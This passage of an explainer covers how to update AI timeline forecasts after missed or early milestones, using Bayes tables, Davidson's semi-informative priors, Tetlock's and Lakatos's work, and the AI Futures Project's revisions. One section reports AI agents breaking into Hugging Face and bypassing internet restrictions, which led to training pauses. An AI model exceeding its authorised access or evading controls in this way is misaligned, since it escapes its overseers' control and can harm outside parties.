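| Mechanism wrong | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

After a miss, belief in the mechanism falls from 0.75 to 0.62. The fast version loses more than half its probability, and the slow version gains some. So the supporters are mostly right that a miss counts against the timing, but it also counts against the mechanism, because a miss was more likely if the mechanism was wrong (0.95) than if it was right but slow (0.75).

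The size of the drop depends heavily on how likely the reader thinks the milestone would be if the mechanism is wrong. If growth in computing power alone had a 25% rather than a 5% chance of producing the milestone, a miss would lower belief in the mechanism only to 0.67, and a hit would raise it to 0.85 instead of 0.97.

Two people who agree on all the likelihoods can still end up far apart if their priors differ. A sceptic might start with 0.05 on the fast version, 0.15 on the slow version and 0.80 on the mechanism being wrong. Their probability that the mechanism is right falls only from 0.20 to 0.14 after a miss, because they expected one, but rises to 0.64 after a hit.

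Under the rule, the old probability always equals the average of the two possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result was beforehand. In the table, 0.38 × 0.97 + 0.62 × 0.62 comes to 0.75, apart from rounding. Someone who says that a hit would strongly support their forecast must therefore lose some confidence after a miss, though only a little if a miss was very likely anyway.

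In AI 2027, for example, the fictional Agent-2 reaches *continual learning* in January 2027, meaning that it keeps learning from new experience after training. When a reader asked what had become of that prediction, Kokotajlo replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that he now expected continual learning to be mostly solved by perhaps January 2029 or 2030, though he was very uncertain. Some Anthropic employees had claimed it would come in 2026. He thought they were probably wrong, but said that if they were right, things would be exactly on track for the scenario. Because he already expected a later date, the absence of continual learning in January 2027 would change his forecast much less than its arrival by then would.

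### Late and early arrivals

A milestone that comes late is very different evidence from one that doesn't come. Suppose the reader also estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive during 2028, a year late at most: 0.20 under the fast version, 0.35 under the slow one and 0.10 if the mechanism is wrong. The possible results then look like this:

| Result | Right and fast | Right and slow | Wrong | Mechanism right |
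|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, by the end of 2027 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Late, during 2028 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Still absent at the end of 2028 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

If the milestone arrives in 2028, the reader's confidence in the mechanism ends up at 0.89, higher than the 0.75 it was before the 2027 miss, and their confidence in the forecast's speed ends up lower. A critic who counted the miss but ignored the later arrival would wrongly conclude that confidence in the mechanism should fall.

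The list of hypotheses doesn't include a world that moves faster than the forecast, so no evidence can raise the probability of one. Suppose the milestone comes a full year early, and the chances of that were 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01 under the three hypotheses. The probability of the fast version rises to 0.83, but even in that version events only keep to the forecast's dates.

To fix this, the reader could have split the 0.40 into 0.30 for the forecast speed and 0.10 for something faster, and given the early arrival a chance of 0.15 under the first and 0.55 under the second. The early milestone would then raise the probability of the faster version from 0.10 to 0.46, making it the most likely of the four. Leaving this line out is a serious mistake, because the record of the expert panels shows that fast progress has often surprised people who forecast AI.

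### Adding evidence that doesn't depend on speed

After the miss at the end of 2027, the reader assigns the mechanism a probability of 0.62. A test of the mechanism whose result doesn't depend on speed is now more useful than waiting for the next dated milestone. For example, the reader might compare companies with similar computing power and staff, and find that those whose researchers rely more on coding AI improve their algorithms faster. Suppose the probability of this finding is 0.8 if the mechanism is right, at either speed, and 0.3 if it is wrong.

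| Hypothesis | After the miss | Chance of the finding | After the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism right and fast | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Mechanism right and slow | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Mechanism wrong | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.19 |

Belief in the mechanism rises to 0.81, higher than before the miss, but the finding doesn't make the reader more confident about timing. It was equally likely under the slow and fast versions, so the slow version is still about 2.2 times as likely as the fast one, as it was after the miss.

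If the comparison had given the opposite result, the likelihoods would have been 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, and belief in the mechanism would have dropped to about 0.32.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation so far assumes that the reader learned nothing about the milestone until its date arrived. This is rarely true of milestones defined by an indicator. If a benchmark score is forecast to reach 90% by December, and the best score in November is 60%, the reader can already tell that the milestone will probably be missed.

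Suppose the reader had followed the indicator through 2027, and by autumn it was so low that they had already revised their probabilities to 0.20 for the fast version, 0.42 for the slow version and 0.38 for the mechanism being wrong. The milestone then has only a 2% chance of arriving by the end of the year under the fast version, 1% under the slow version and practically none if the mechanism is wrong. When the year ends without it, each of the reader's probabilities changes by less than half a percentage point.

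A reader who forgets this and applies the original likelihoods again in December will cut belief in the mechanism from 0.62 to 0.51, counting the same bad news twice. AI 2027's time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 is a real example. Astra's reported horizon in September was so far short of three work weeks that anyone who had taken that figure into account would learn almost nothing from a miss on 31 December. A hit, however, would be a large surprise and should prompt a large update.

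Missed milestones count as separate evidence only if, under each hypothesis, missing one doesn't make missing the others more likely. If three misses meet this condition and each has the likelihoods in the first table, belief in the mechanism falls from 0.75 to 0.43. Three scores on similar coding benchmarks would not meet it, because one delayed model could cause all three misses. The right update would then be much closer to that for a single miss.

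### What waiting does to a forecast

Many forecasts of transformative AI give a date for the event itself but few milestones on the way. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether the project's model could be tested before an Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended. Even before then, each year without the event is weak evidence about when it will come. How that evidence changes the forecast depends on the shape of the forecast's probability distribution.

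Take three forecasters who all give a median wait of three years. Alice thinks the event has the same chance of happening every year, about 21%, so her hazard rate is constant. Ben thinks it will certainly happen within six years and is equally likely at any time in them. Carla gives it a 1 in 4 chance in the first year, 1 in 5 in the second if the first was empty, then 1 in 6, and so on. This is their median *remaining* wait as the empty years go by:

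| Years passed without the event | Alice (constant hazard) | Ben (six-year window) | Carla (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 3 years | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| 5 | 3 years | 0.5 years | 8 years |

Alice is certain of the yearly chance, so a year without the event doesn't change her estimate of it, just as tails on a fair coin doesn't change the odds of the next toss. Ben's expected wait gets shorter because he is sure the event will come before his window ends.

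Carla's gets longer because she is unsure how hard the problem is. A simpler forecaster of her kind might consider yearly chances of 40% and 5% equally likely, for an average of 22.5%. Three empty years are four times as likely at the 5% rate, so the probability of the 40% rate falls from a half to a fifth, and the average chance for the next year falls to 12%. As in the milestone tables, the fast hypothesis loses the most probability. Carla's distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very long waits keep a substantial probability.

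The forecast *date* moves later in all three cases. After one year without the milestone, Alice's median date has moved back by a year, Ben's by six months and Carla's by two years. None of them has made a mistake, so a date that keeps moving later isn't proof of bad forecasting, and it becomes suspicious only after a long time. If Alice's 21% annual chance was right from the start, there was still a one in eight chance of nine years in a row without the milestone.

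The comparison also gives a rough check on a published revision. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later. Nine months of waiting would account for nine months of that shift under a constant hazard, and 18 months under Carla's distribution. The rest must have come from new evidence or, as in his case, from a new model. Waiting can't make a median date earlier, so when his date moved earlier again during 2026, the whole shift must have had another cause.

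A reader asked the Project whether a year of data would narrow its uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive. The Project replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that evidence for a later arrival could widen it. If growth in compute and research staff slows, as the Project expects, the remaining progress would be spread over more years. Carla's forecast widens in a similar way. At the start, the middle half of her distribution runs from one to nine years ahead, and a year later it runs from about 1.3 to 12.

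### The letter in the desk

Ben's forecast assumes that the event will eventually happen. If a forecaster allows that it might never happen, years without the event have two effects that seem to contradict each other.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, using the example of a missing letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant has put the letter in a desk with eight drawers, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one by one. After each empty drawer, what is the chance that the letter is in the next one, and what is the chance that it is in the desk at all?

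One student in their study found a neat way to work this out. Since each drawer has a 10% chance and "somewhere else" has 20%, one can imagine ten equally likely places, two of which are drawers that can't be opened. Each empty drawer removes one place. After *i* empty drawers, 10 − *i* places remain, and 8 − *i* of them are in the desk:

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the next drawer | Chance that it is in the desk |
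|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| 4 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 7 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

As the search goes on, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer more than triples, while the chance that it is in the desk at all falls by more than half. The "hope function" describes how these chances change. *Hope Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many forecasts pose the same problem.

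In the AI version, the drawers are the years from 2027 to 2034, and "somewhere else" means later or never. A forecaster who starts with these numbers and sees seven empty years should be less confident than ever that the event will happen by 2034, but should give it a higher chance of happening in the coming year than at the start of any earlier year. People who stop preparing because the forecast has "failed every year so far" are reacting only to the fall in the first probability, while those who say the event must be due now are reacting only to the rise in the second.

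Both 2027 and 2034 had a 10% chance at the start, so the rise doesn't mean that 2034 was originally the more likely year. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a Graham Greene story in which six guests take turns to pull crackers, one of which may contain a bomb. A woman pushes to the front because she thinks the odds will never be so good again. If there is a 50% chance that the bomb is real, every place in the queue carries the same 1 in 12 risk beforehand. The risk rises for later guests only if the earlier ones survive.

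Few people get these numbers right. Of the 61 American students in the main study, none gave the correct three probabilities on any numerical version of the problem, and only 12 correctly had the long-run chance falling and the short-run chance rising. In about two-thirds of the answers, the student kept one number fixed. Some kept the chance for the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, which makes the last drawer 80% likely. Others kept each remaining drawer at 10%, so the chance for the desk fell by ten points with each empty drawer and ended at 10% instead of 33%.

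People make both errors when they talk about AI. If someone repeats "I still think there's an 80% chance by 2034" every year without new evidence, they are fitting the same probability into fewer years. Subtracting a fixed amount for each year the milestone doesn't arrive lowers the probability too fast.

Falk and colleagues then gave people a picture of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. In their larger survey, 67% of 109 students got the chances for the next drawer right, and 44% got the chances for the unlocked part of the desk right. The same students then tried an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus that might have stopped running for the night, and none of them solved it. A forecaster waiting for an event faces the same kind of problem as the bus question, and should do the calculation on paper.

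The next-year chance rises steadily only if the years in the window are equally likely. For the forecaster in an earlier example, who gave 10%, 20%, 15% and 10% to the years from 2026 to 2029, it peaks at 22% in 2027, then falls to 21% in 2028 and 18% in 2029. Someone who expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030 in effect gives more probability to each year before then than to each year after.

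### A prior from the history of failure

All these calculations need a starting probability. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021), then working for Open Philanthropy, tried to find one that uses as little knowledge of AI as possible. He asked readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only how much research and computing power went into the field each year and that AGI had not yet arrived. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

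The classic method is Laplace's rule, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If all *n* trials so far have failed, the chance of success on the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson rejected this because of what the rule implies about 1956. It would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Nobody should think that about a very ambitious project, and the excessive optimism carries over into the estimate for 2036. He therefore replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, *p*, which the forecaster chooses. After *n* failures,

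**chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/p + n)**

If *p* is 1/300, the chance after 64 failures is 1 in 364. The probability of at least one success in the following 16 years is then about 4%. Other values of *p* give these results, with AI research starting in 1956 and one trial per year:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research | Chance for the next year, after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
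|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 1 in 114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 1 in 164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1 in 364 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

This is Carla's distribution. She started with *p* = 1/4, but for any *p* the median wait grows by a year with each year that passes without the milestone.

In the table, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI by less than a fifth if *p* = 1/300, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The common sceptical argument that people have been promising AGI since the 1950s and it never comes should therefore only modestly lower a forecast that started there. The same failures matter more to people who began as optimists, cutting the yearly chance by more than half if *p* = 1/50. In this model, giving AGI only about a 1% chance by 2036 requires having expected it to take many centuries before research even began, so most of that pessimism must come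 from something other than the failures.

The forecaster also chooses how much confidence to place in *p*. The general formula expresses this by dividing *n* by *v*, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes. The formula above sets *v* to 1. If *p* is 1/100 and 100 years pass without success, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 200 when *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 when *v* is 10. A very large *v* gives Alice's constant hazard. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1 because nobody in 1956 had reason to be very confident about how hard AGI would be.

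### How low is the first-trial probability?

Davidson's best guess for *p* was about 1/300, in a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He estimated *p* by comparing AGI with four groups of other achievements.

- Technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years, and took values of *p* from 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic).
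- Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. If there are ten of them and fewer than half of one should arrive per decade, *p* must be below about 1/100.
- Past developments that transformed work and society. Counting two of them in history gave an upper limit of 1/130.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures, which get solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year.

Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak. The list of successful technologies leaves out fields that failed, which he tried to correct for, and it is doubtful that proving a conjecture resembles building AGI. The data on conjectures are the best of the set, but he considered them the least relevant. Varying *p* across his range moves the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 9%. When a trial is one year, no other choice changes the estimate as much.

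A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went further and called the method useless. The commenter argued that there was no clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, so it makes no sense to give one a probability or let it affect all later trials. Taken literally, this is correct, because nobody in 1956 ran an experiment that might have produced AGI that year.

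But someone can choose *p* without having a belief about 1956. A value of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century of research, and someone can hold an opinion about that without believing that research consists of trials. Davidson also tested a model in which AGI needs several steps in sequence, so the chance is tiny at first and rises later. When he set both models to give the same chance over the first 100 years, their yearly chances after about 50 years were within a factor of two of each other. The objection is stronger against the claim that reference classes can settle *p*.

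*p* is also easy to confuse with the result. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the original version of that explainer, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the chance by 2036 that follows from 1/300. Using 4% as *p* in the formula would give about 15% by 2036.

### What counts as a trial?

A trial can be a month instead of a year, and this makes no difference as long as the forecaster lowers *p* to keep the chance over a century the same. Counting trials in units of research effort or computing power instead of time does matter, because both have grown much faster in some periods than in others.

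Davidson tried two alternatives to counting each calendar year as a trial. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. He assumed this total grew by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for a typical field, so each year contained more trials than usual. In the other, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute.

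In the compute version, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how much compute grows that year. A tenfold increase counts as about 230 trials and a doubling as about 70, so a year in which the largest training run doubles has less than a third as many chances of success as a year in which it grows tenfold. A year of slow growth without AGI is therefore weaker evidence against AGI than a year of fast growth without it, which seems right if compute drives progress. Readers who doubt that compute drives progress have reason to give this version less weight.

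A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed counting people who take an interest in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, half of all such people live within the last doubling before AGI, so anyone who is one of them should expect it soon. This reason for bringing the date closer is questionable because research and computing power help to cause AGI, while a popular film could double interest in the subject. The argument also assumes that one can treat oneself as a random draw from everyone who will ever be interested, and the answer changes with the definition of "interested".

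Davidson combined his versions by giving each a starting weight and then updating the weights based on the record of failure. In one example, *p* was equally likely to be 1/10, 1/100 or 1/1000 in 1956. By 2020, the weights on these values were 7%, 36% and 56%. The updated weights give a 5.4% chance by 2036, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

Davidson treated the possibility that AGI can't be built like the possibility that the letter isn't in the desk. If its initial probability is 20% and *p* is 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise it only to 23%. If *p* is 1/10, they raise it to 67%, which Davidson found so implausible that he took it as an argument against high values of *p*. With everything included, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

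### Bringing in measured progress

Davidson also calculated that his estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. That condition has since been met. Most of the drop may come from having fewer years left. In the calendar-year version with *p* = 1/300, five more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. The yearly chance barely changes, and almost the entire fall comes from having 11 years left instead of 16.

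Neither figure is a sensible forecast for someone reading in late 2026, because the person in isolation knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson accepted that the method is less useful when people can measure how far a field has come and how fast it is moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. Time horizons and coding uplift are attempts to measure this progress in AI. In 2021 he expected this kind of evidence to lower the near-term estimate, because AI systems were so far from AGI.

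His prior of 4.6%, or odds of about 1 to 21, can still be the starting point for a Bayesian update. If a reader judges that the progress of the past few years was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it doesn't, the odds become about 10 to 21, or a probability of 33%. With a ratio of 50, they become about 50 to 21, or 71%. The ratio is a matter of judgement, but writing it down helps readers see whether they disagree about how surprising recent progress is or about how hard AGI seemed in the first place.

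The ratio should include only evidence that the prior doesn't already reflect. Part of the 4.6% comes from the version that counts increases in compute as trials, so it already reflects growth in training compute. A reader who raises the odds because training runs have become larger is counting that growth twice. The ratio should include what AI systems have proved able to do with that compute, because that is new evidence.

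## Finding the cause of a miss and keeping revisions accountable

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much confidence to lose after a missed milestone, but not to decide which part of the forecast to revise. Someone who blames slow data-centre construction will change a different number from someone who concludes that AI doesn't speed up AI research. Both can then publish a new date, so readers need to know what evidence it rests on and whether the forecaster would have accepted the same explanation for a rival's miss.

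### Six causes to check in order

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement was wrong | The result changes when someone fixes faulty tasks, adds harder ones or includes missing models | The recorded value, and nothing else yet |
| The threshold was misplaced | The indicator reached its threshold on time, but the event didn't follow | The threshold |
| Inputs fell short | Compute, staff or spending grew more slowly than forecast, but each unit bought the expected progress | The forecast of inputs |
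| Inputs yielded less | Inputs grew as forecast, but the indicator rose less for each tenfold increase | The slope of the curve |
| A condition failed | Something happened that the forecast had excluded in writing, and it can account for the length of the delay | The dates, by the length of that delay |
| The mechanism is wrong | The cause was present and the effect was missing | The causal claim and every date that depends on it |

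Measurement comes first because the later checks use the measured value. The mechanism comes last because a late milestone is strong evidence against it only if the causes it depends on were present. But a forecaster can nearly always think of a reason to stop before the last row, so each diagnosis needs its own evidence. If none of the first five has any, the forecaster should attribute the miss to the mechanism.

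The first two causes, a poor indicator and a wrong threshold, are easy to confuse. In November 2026, Naam argued that METR's time horizon had misled forecasters about real work. The length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% success had grown far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's trend implied. If METR's horizon is always ten times as long as the horizon on a company's real tasks, a forecaster can keep METR's measure and raise the threshold tenfold. If the ratio grows from 10 to 20 to 40, no fixed threshold will work, and the forecaster needs a different indicator. Naam reports a growing gap, which suggests that the indicator is at fault, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to confirm this.

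Shortfalls in inputs and in yield often occur together. A forecaster can separate them with

**doublings of the indicator = tenfold increases in compute × doublings per tenfold increase**

Suppose forecasters predicted that training compute would grow 100-fold in two years and that an indicator would double three times for each tenfold increase. They would expect six doublings, but only four occurred. Compute grew only 40-fold, or 1.6 tenfold increases, so the indicator doubled 2.5 times per tenfold increase. At the predicted rate of three, that much compute would have produced 4.8 doublings. Slower compute growth therefore accounts for 1.2 of the two missing doublings, and the lower rate accounts for the other 0.8. This calculation requires physical compute, not effective compute.

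### When a pause explains a late milestone

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zvi's *AI #188* attributes this to "alignment failures".

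The AI Futures Project could reasonably say that the training pauses broke a condition of its forecasts. On 16 August, two days before OpenAI announced the first pause, Lifland and colleagues limited their forecasts to a world in which AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Because they stated this condition before the announcement, nobody can accuse them of inventing it to excuse a miss.

A broken condition can explain only as much delay as it caused. Zvi's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November, so the gap between the shelved model and its successor was at most about eight weeks. Adding the two-week pause in August gives two and a half months, or about 0.6 of a doubling if time horizons double every four months. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AI 2027's horizon forecast for the end of 2026 was about four doublings too high. The pauses can't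 explain most of that error, and the September pause can't explain any of it, because Astra was already out.

The new model may also be a poor substitute for the old one. In *AI #197*, Zvi calls it the latest frontier model but thinks it took steps back in many kinds of usefulness. That would be a reason to allow for a somewhat longer delay at OpenAI. But Anthropic and Google kept releasing models, so it would not be a reason to push back the date for a milestone that any leading company could meet.

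The shelved release is harder to classify than the pauses. If OpenAI withheld a working model out of caution, the condition failed. But a model that exceeds its authorised limits may not work well enough, and making it reliable is a technical problem. Brendan Halstead suggested in August that alignment might become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. On that view, the shelved release is evidence about how fast AI can advance and belongs in the fourth row of the table. A forecaster should choose between the two readings before the next such case.

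A forecaster is using a pause as an excuse if they add the condition after the miss, claim more delay than the pause caused, or apply the condition only to late milestones.

### How experts defend failed predictions

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He asked some of them how likely an outcome was if their own view was correct, and how likely if a rival view was correct. From these estimates he calculated how far each expert should change their mind once the outcome was known. Experts who had been wrong changed their minds much less than their own estimates implied they should.

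They defended their predictions in seven ways:

- The conditions for the prediction hadn't been met.
- An outside shock had intervened.
- The predicted outcome had almost happened.
- The prediction was only off on timing.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
- Something improbable had happened, as it sometimes must.

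Any of these defences can be true. For example, some experts who had expected Communist hardliners to regain control of the Soviet Union pointed to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded with more competent plotters. Tetlock objected that experts used the defences much more after failures than after successes, although a correct prediction may also have been lucky.

"Off on timing" is the most tempting defence of a missed AI forecast, because a mechanism such as AI speeding up AI research could operate at several speeds. The defence is legitimate if the forecaster gave the slower version a probability beforehand and also lowers their confidence in the mechanism after a miss. Without a limit on the delay, it can excuse any missed forecast. AI 2027 dates automated coding to about 21 months after its publication, and its allowance for events running five times slower would extend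 that date to January 2034.

People can be generous to forecasts they like in the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, experts and the public had underestimated progress, and only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. He calls the leaders' error small and says a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Taking 18 months means progress at a third of the promised pace. If AI 2027 gets the same allowance, its date for automated coding can slip to mid-2030 and still count as roughly right.

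Milestones that arrive early need a diagnosis as much as those that arrive late. Todd applied his scoring to his own forecast. In March 2025 he had argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: more initial training, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and better software for agents. All four have continued so far, but he underestimated the capabilities that AI would have by the end of 2026. In terms of the table, the inputs continued as he expected but yielded more than he thought.

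### Lakatos's test for a repaired theory

The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked when scientists may rescue a theory that has made a wrong prediction. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he imagined an astronomer who finds that a planet strays from the path Newton's theory predicts and suggests that an unseen second planet is pulling on it. When a bigger telescope finds nothing, the astronomer proposes that a dust cloud hides the second planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments.

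Each of these repairs can be tested, so they are better than simply refusing to give up. Lakatos called a series of repairs *progressive* if each new version predicts something the old one didn't, and some of these new predictions turn out to be true. If the repairs only account for facts already known, the series is *degenerating*. The history of Newton's theory includes an example of each. Astronomers explained Uranus's odd motion with an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. They also tried to explain Mercury's odd motion with an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist.

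Suppose a coding milestone has not arrived by its forecast date. A forecaster who only moves the date back two years predicts nothing new except the date. If the forecaster instead attributes the delay to slow growth in compute, then capability for a given amount of compute should be as high as the original forecast implied, and companies with more compute should be further ahead. If the data contradict either prediction, the revision has failed, and the forecaster may find this out years before the new date.

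Lakatos thought a degenerating programme might recover, so he set no deadline for abandoning one. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that the test then has no practical force, because a defender can always ask for more time. He added that any deadline would be arbitrary, since the programme might succeed just after it. He was right about both, but a forecaster can accept an arbitrary deadline if they choose it before knowing the result. Missing the deadline should then greatly reduce the forecast's credibility without proving it false.

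One way to set such a limit is to find the date by which the milestone has a 90% chance of occurring if the mechanism is right. Suppose a forecaster thinks the mechanism has a 75% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, there is a 95% chance the milestone won't occur by that date. If the date passes without the milestone, the probability that the mechanism is right falls to 24%. The forecaster should write down the date and this consequence. They may later find good reasons to extend the limit, but readers will be able to see that it was extended.

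When forecasters revise a forecast after a miss, they should add a new dated prediction that follows from their explanation of the miss. For example, someone who blames a chip shortage in January might predict how much compute the largest training run will use by December. Forecasters should also examine successes as closely as failures, asking whether the predicted cause was present and whether another cause could have produced the same result.

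### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published more about its changes of mind than most forecasters. The table combines its record of past median forecasts with later updates. It uses the Project's definition of AGI as AI that matches top human experts.

| Revision | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point, when *AI 2027* came out |
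| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors in the first model, new data, a discussion |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model with different assumptions |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | New data and, for Kokotajlo, a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods and a new condition |
| November 2026 | Close to the end of 2027 | Close to the end of 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

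The entries for November are approximate, because the Project gave a range of 35% to 65% across its forecasters for AGI before 2028.

In July 2025, Lifland moved his median two years later after correcting errors in the first model and seeing METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down. In August, Kokotajlo also moved his later after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and in November he said that things were going somewhat slower than in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then introduced a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. The Project attributed a significant part of this change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. The old model's treatment of this speedup had also failed titotal's test of running the model backwards.

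The largest single postponement therefore came mainly from a better model, not from a finding that AI had slowed down. Kokotajlo explained that the model had clashed with his intuition and he had mostly gone with the model. A reader of the Project's blog quoted this explanation and lost some trust in him because of it. But a forecaster who publishes a model and then overrides it whenever its dates feel wrong would give readers even less to check.

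Marcus treated Kokotajlo's later date as vindication. Some of the errors were real, and critics had found them before Marcus's post. But the dates moved back towards the original ones within a year, and sceptics should explain that too. Marcus's claim about Trump's second term has a deadline, which makes it easier to test than most sceptical claims.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributes the earlier dates to new data and revised estimates. It switched to METR's newer tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both men then shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years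 of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple calculation shows how much this last change matters. From a horizon of 1.5 hours, three working years are 12 doublings away and one working year is 10.4. With constant doubling times, the wait would fall as follows:

| | Doubling time of 5.5 months | Doubling time of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years needed | 66 months | 48 months |
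| One year needed | 57 months | 42 months |

Together, the two changes shorten the forecast by about 24 months. The lower threshold accounts for about nine of those months if the forecaster changes it first and about six if they change it second, or between a quarter and a little over a third of the total. The rest comes from the change in doubling time, which is based on new measurements that Kokotajlo and Lifland had to interpret. These shares are only a rough guide, because the Project's full model includes feedbacks and its forecast moved by less than 24 months.

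Lifland made a similar revision without lowering his threshold. His required horizon was about 125 years, so his forecast contained many more doublings than Kokotajlo's. If doublings took a constant amount of time, shortening each by a month would bring his forecast forward by about 17 months. Kokotajlo's threshold cut looks less suspicious given that Lifland's forecast moved a similar amount from the change in doubling time alone.

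Still, lowering the threshold because a model did well needs a check. Opus 4.6's long horizon had already raised the trend line. If Kokotajlo was impressed by the same long tasks, lowering the threshold counted them twice. If he was impressed because the model was more useful in real work than its horizon suggested, the cut was justified. He could have made the cut testable by predicting how much real coding work models with a given horizon would do by the end of the year. He should also be willing to raise the threshold if a later model with a long horizon disappoints its users.

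In August 2026, the Project's dates moved only slightly, although it changed a great deal in its forecasts. It added the methods based on uplift and revenue, and made the forecasts conditional on no deliberate slowdown. It also corrected an approximation that ignored AI's present contribution to progress and would have made the forecast too early. New data on research taste led Lifland to expect research taste to improve a little faster. When several changes partly cancel out, a small total shift can hide large disagreements about each change, so a forecaster should publish the effect of each one separately.

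One outside report caused most of the November 2026 revision. According to Zvi, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The older record is less complete. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2035 in 2024, in two changes. He later wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he made them. He suspected that one was due to faster progress, such as GPT-4, and the other to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. His case shows how quickly the reasons for a 15-year revision can be lost. He could have preserved them by writing a sentence about each change on the day he made it.

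### Checking a hit as closely as a miss

METR's findings at Anthropic surprised forecasters in the direction many of them had warned about. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the implied 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress was five months ahead of AI 2027. AI 2027's 1.9-fold speedup for the end of 2026 covers only algorithmic progress, so comparing the two figures directly understates METR's result. That result is the best support so far for the claim that AI accelerates AI research, and it needs the same checks as a miss.

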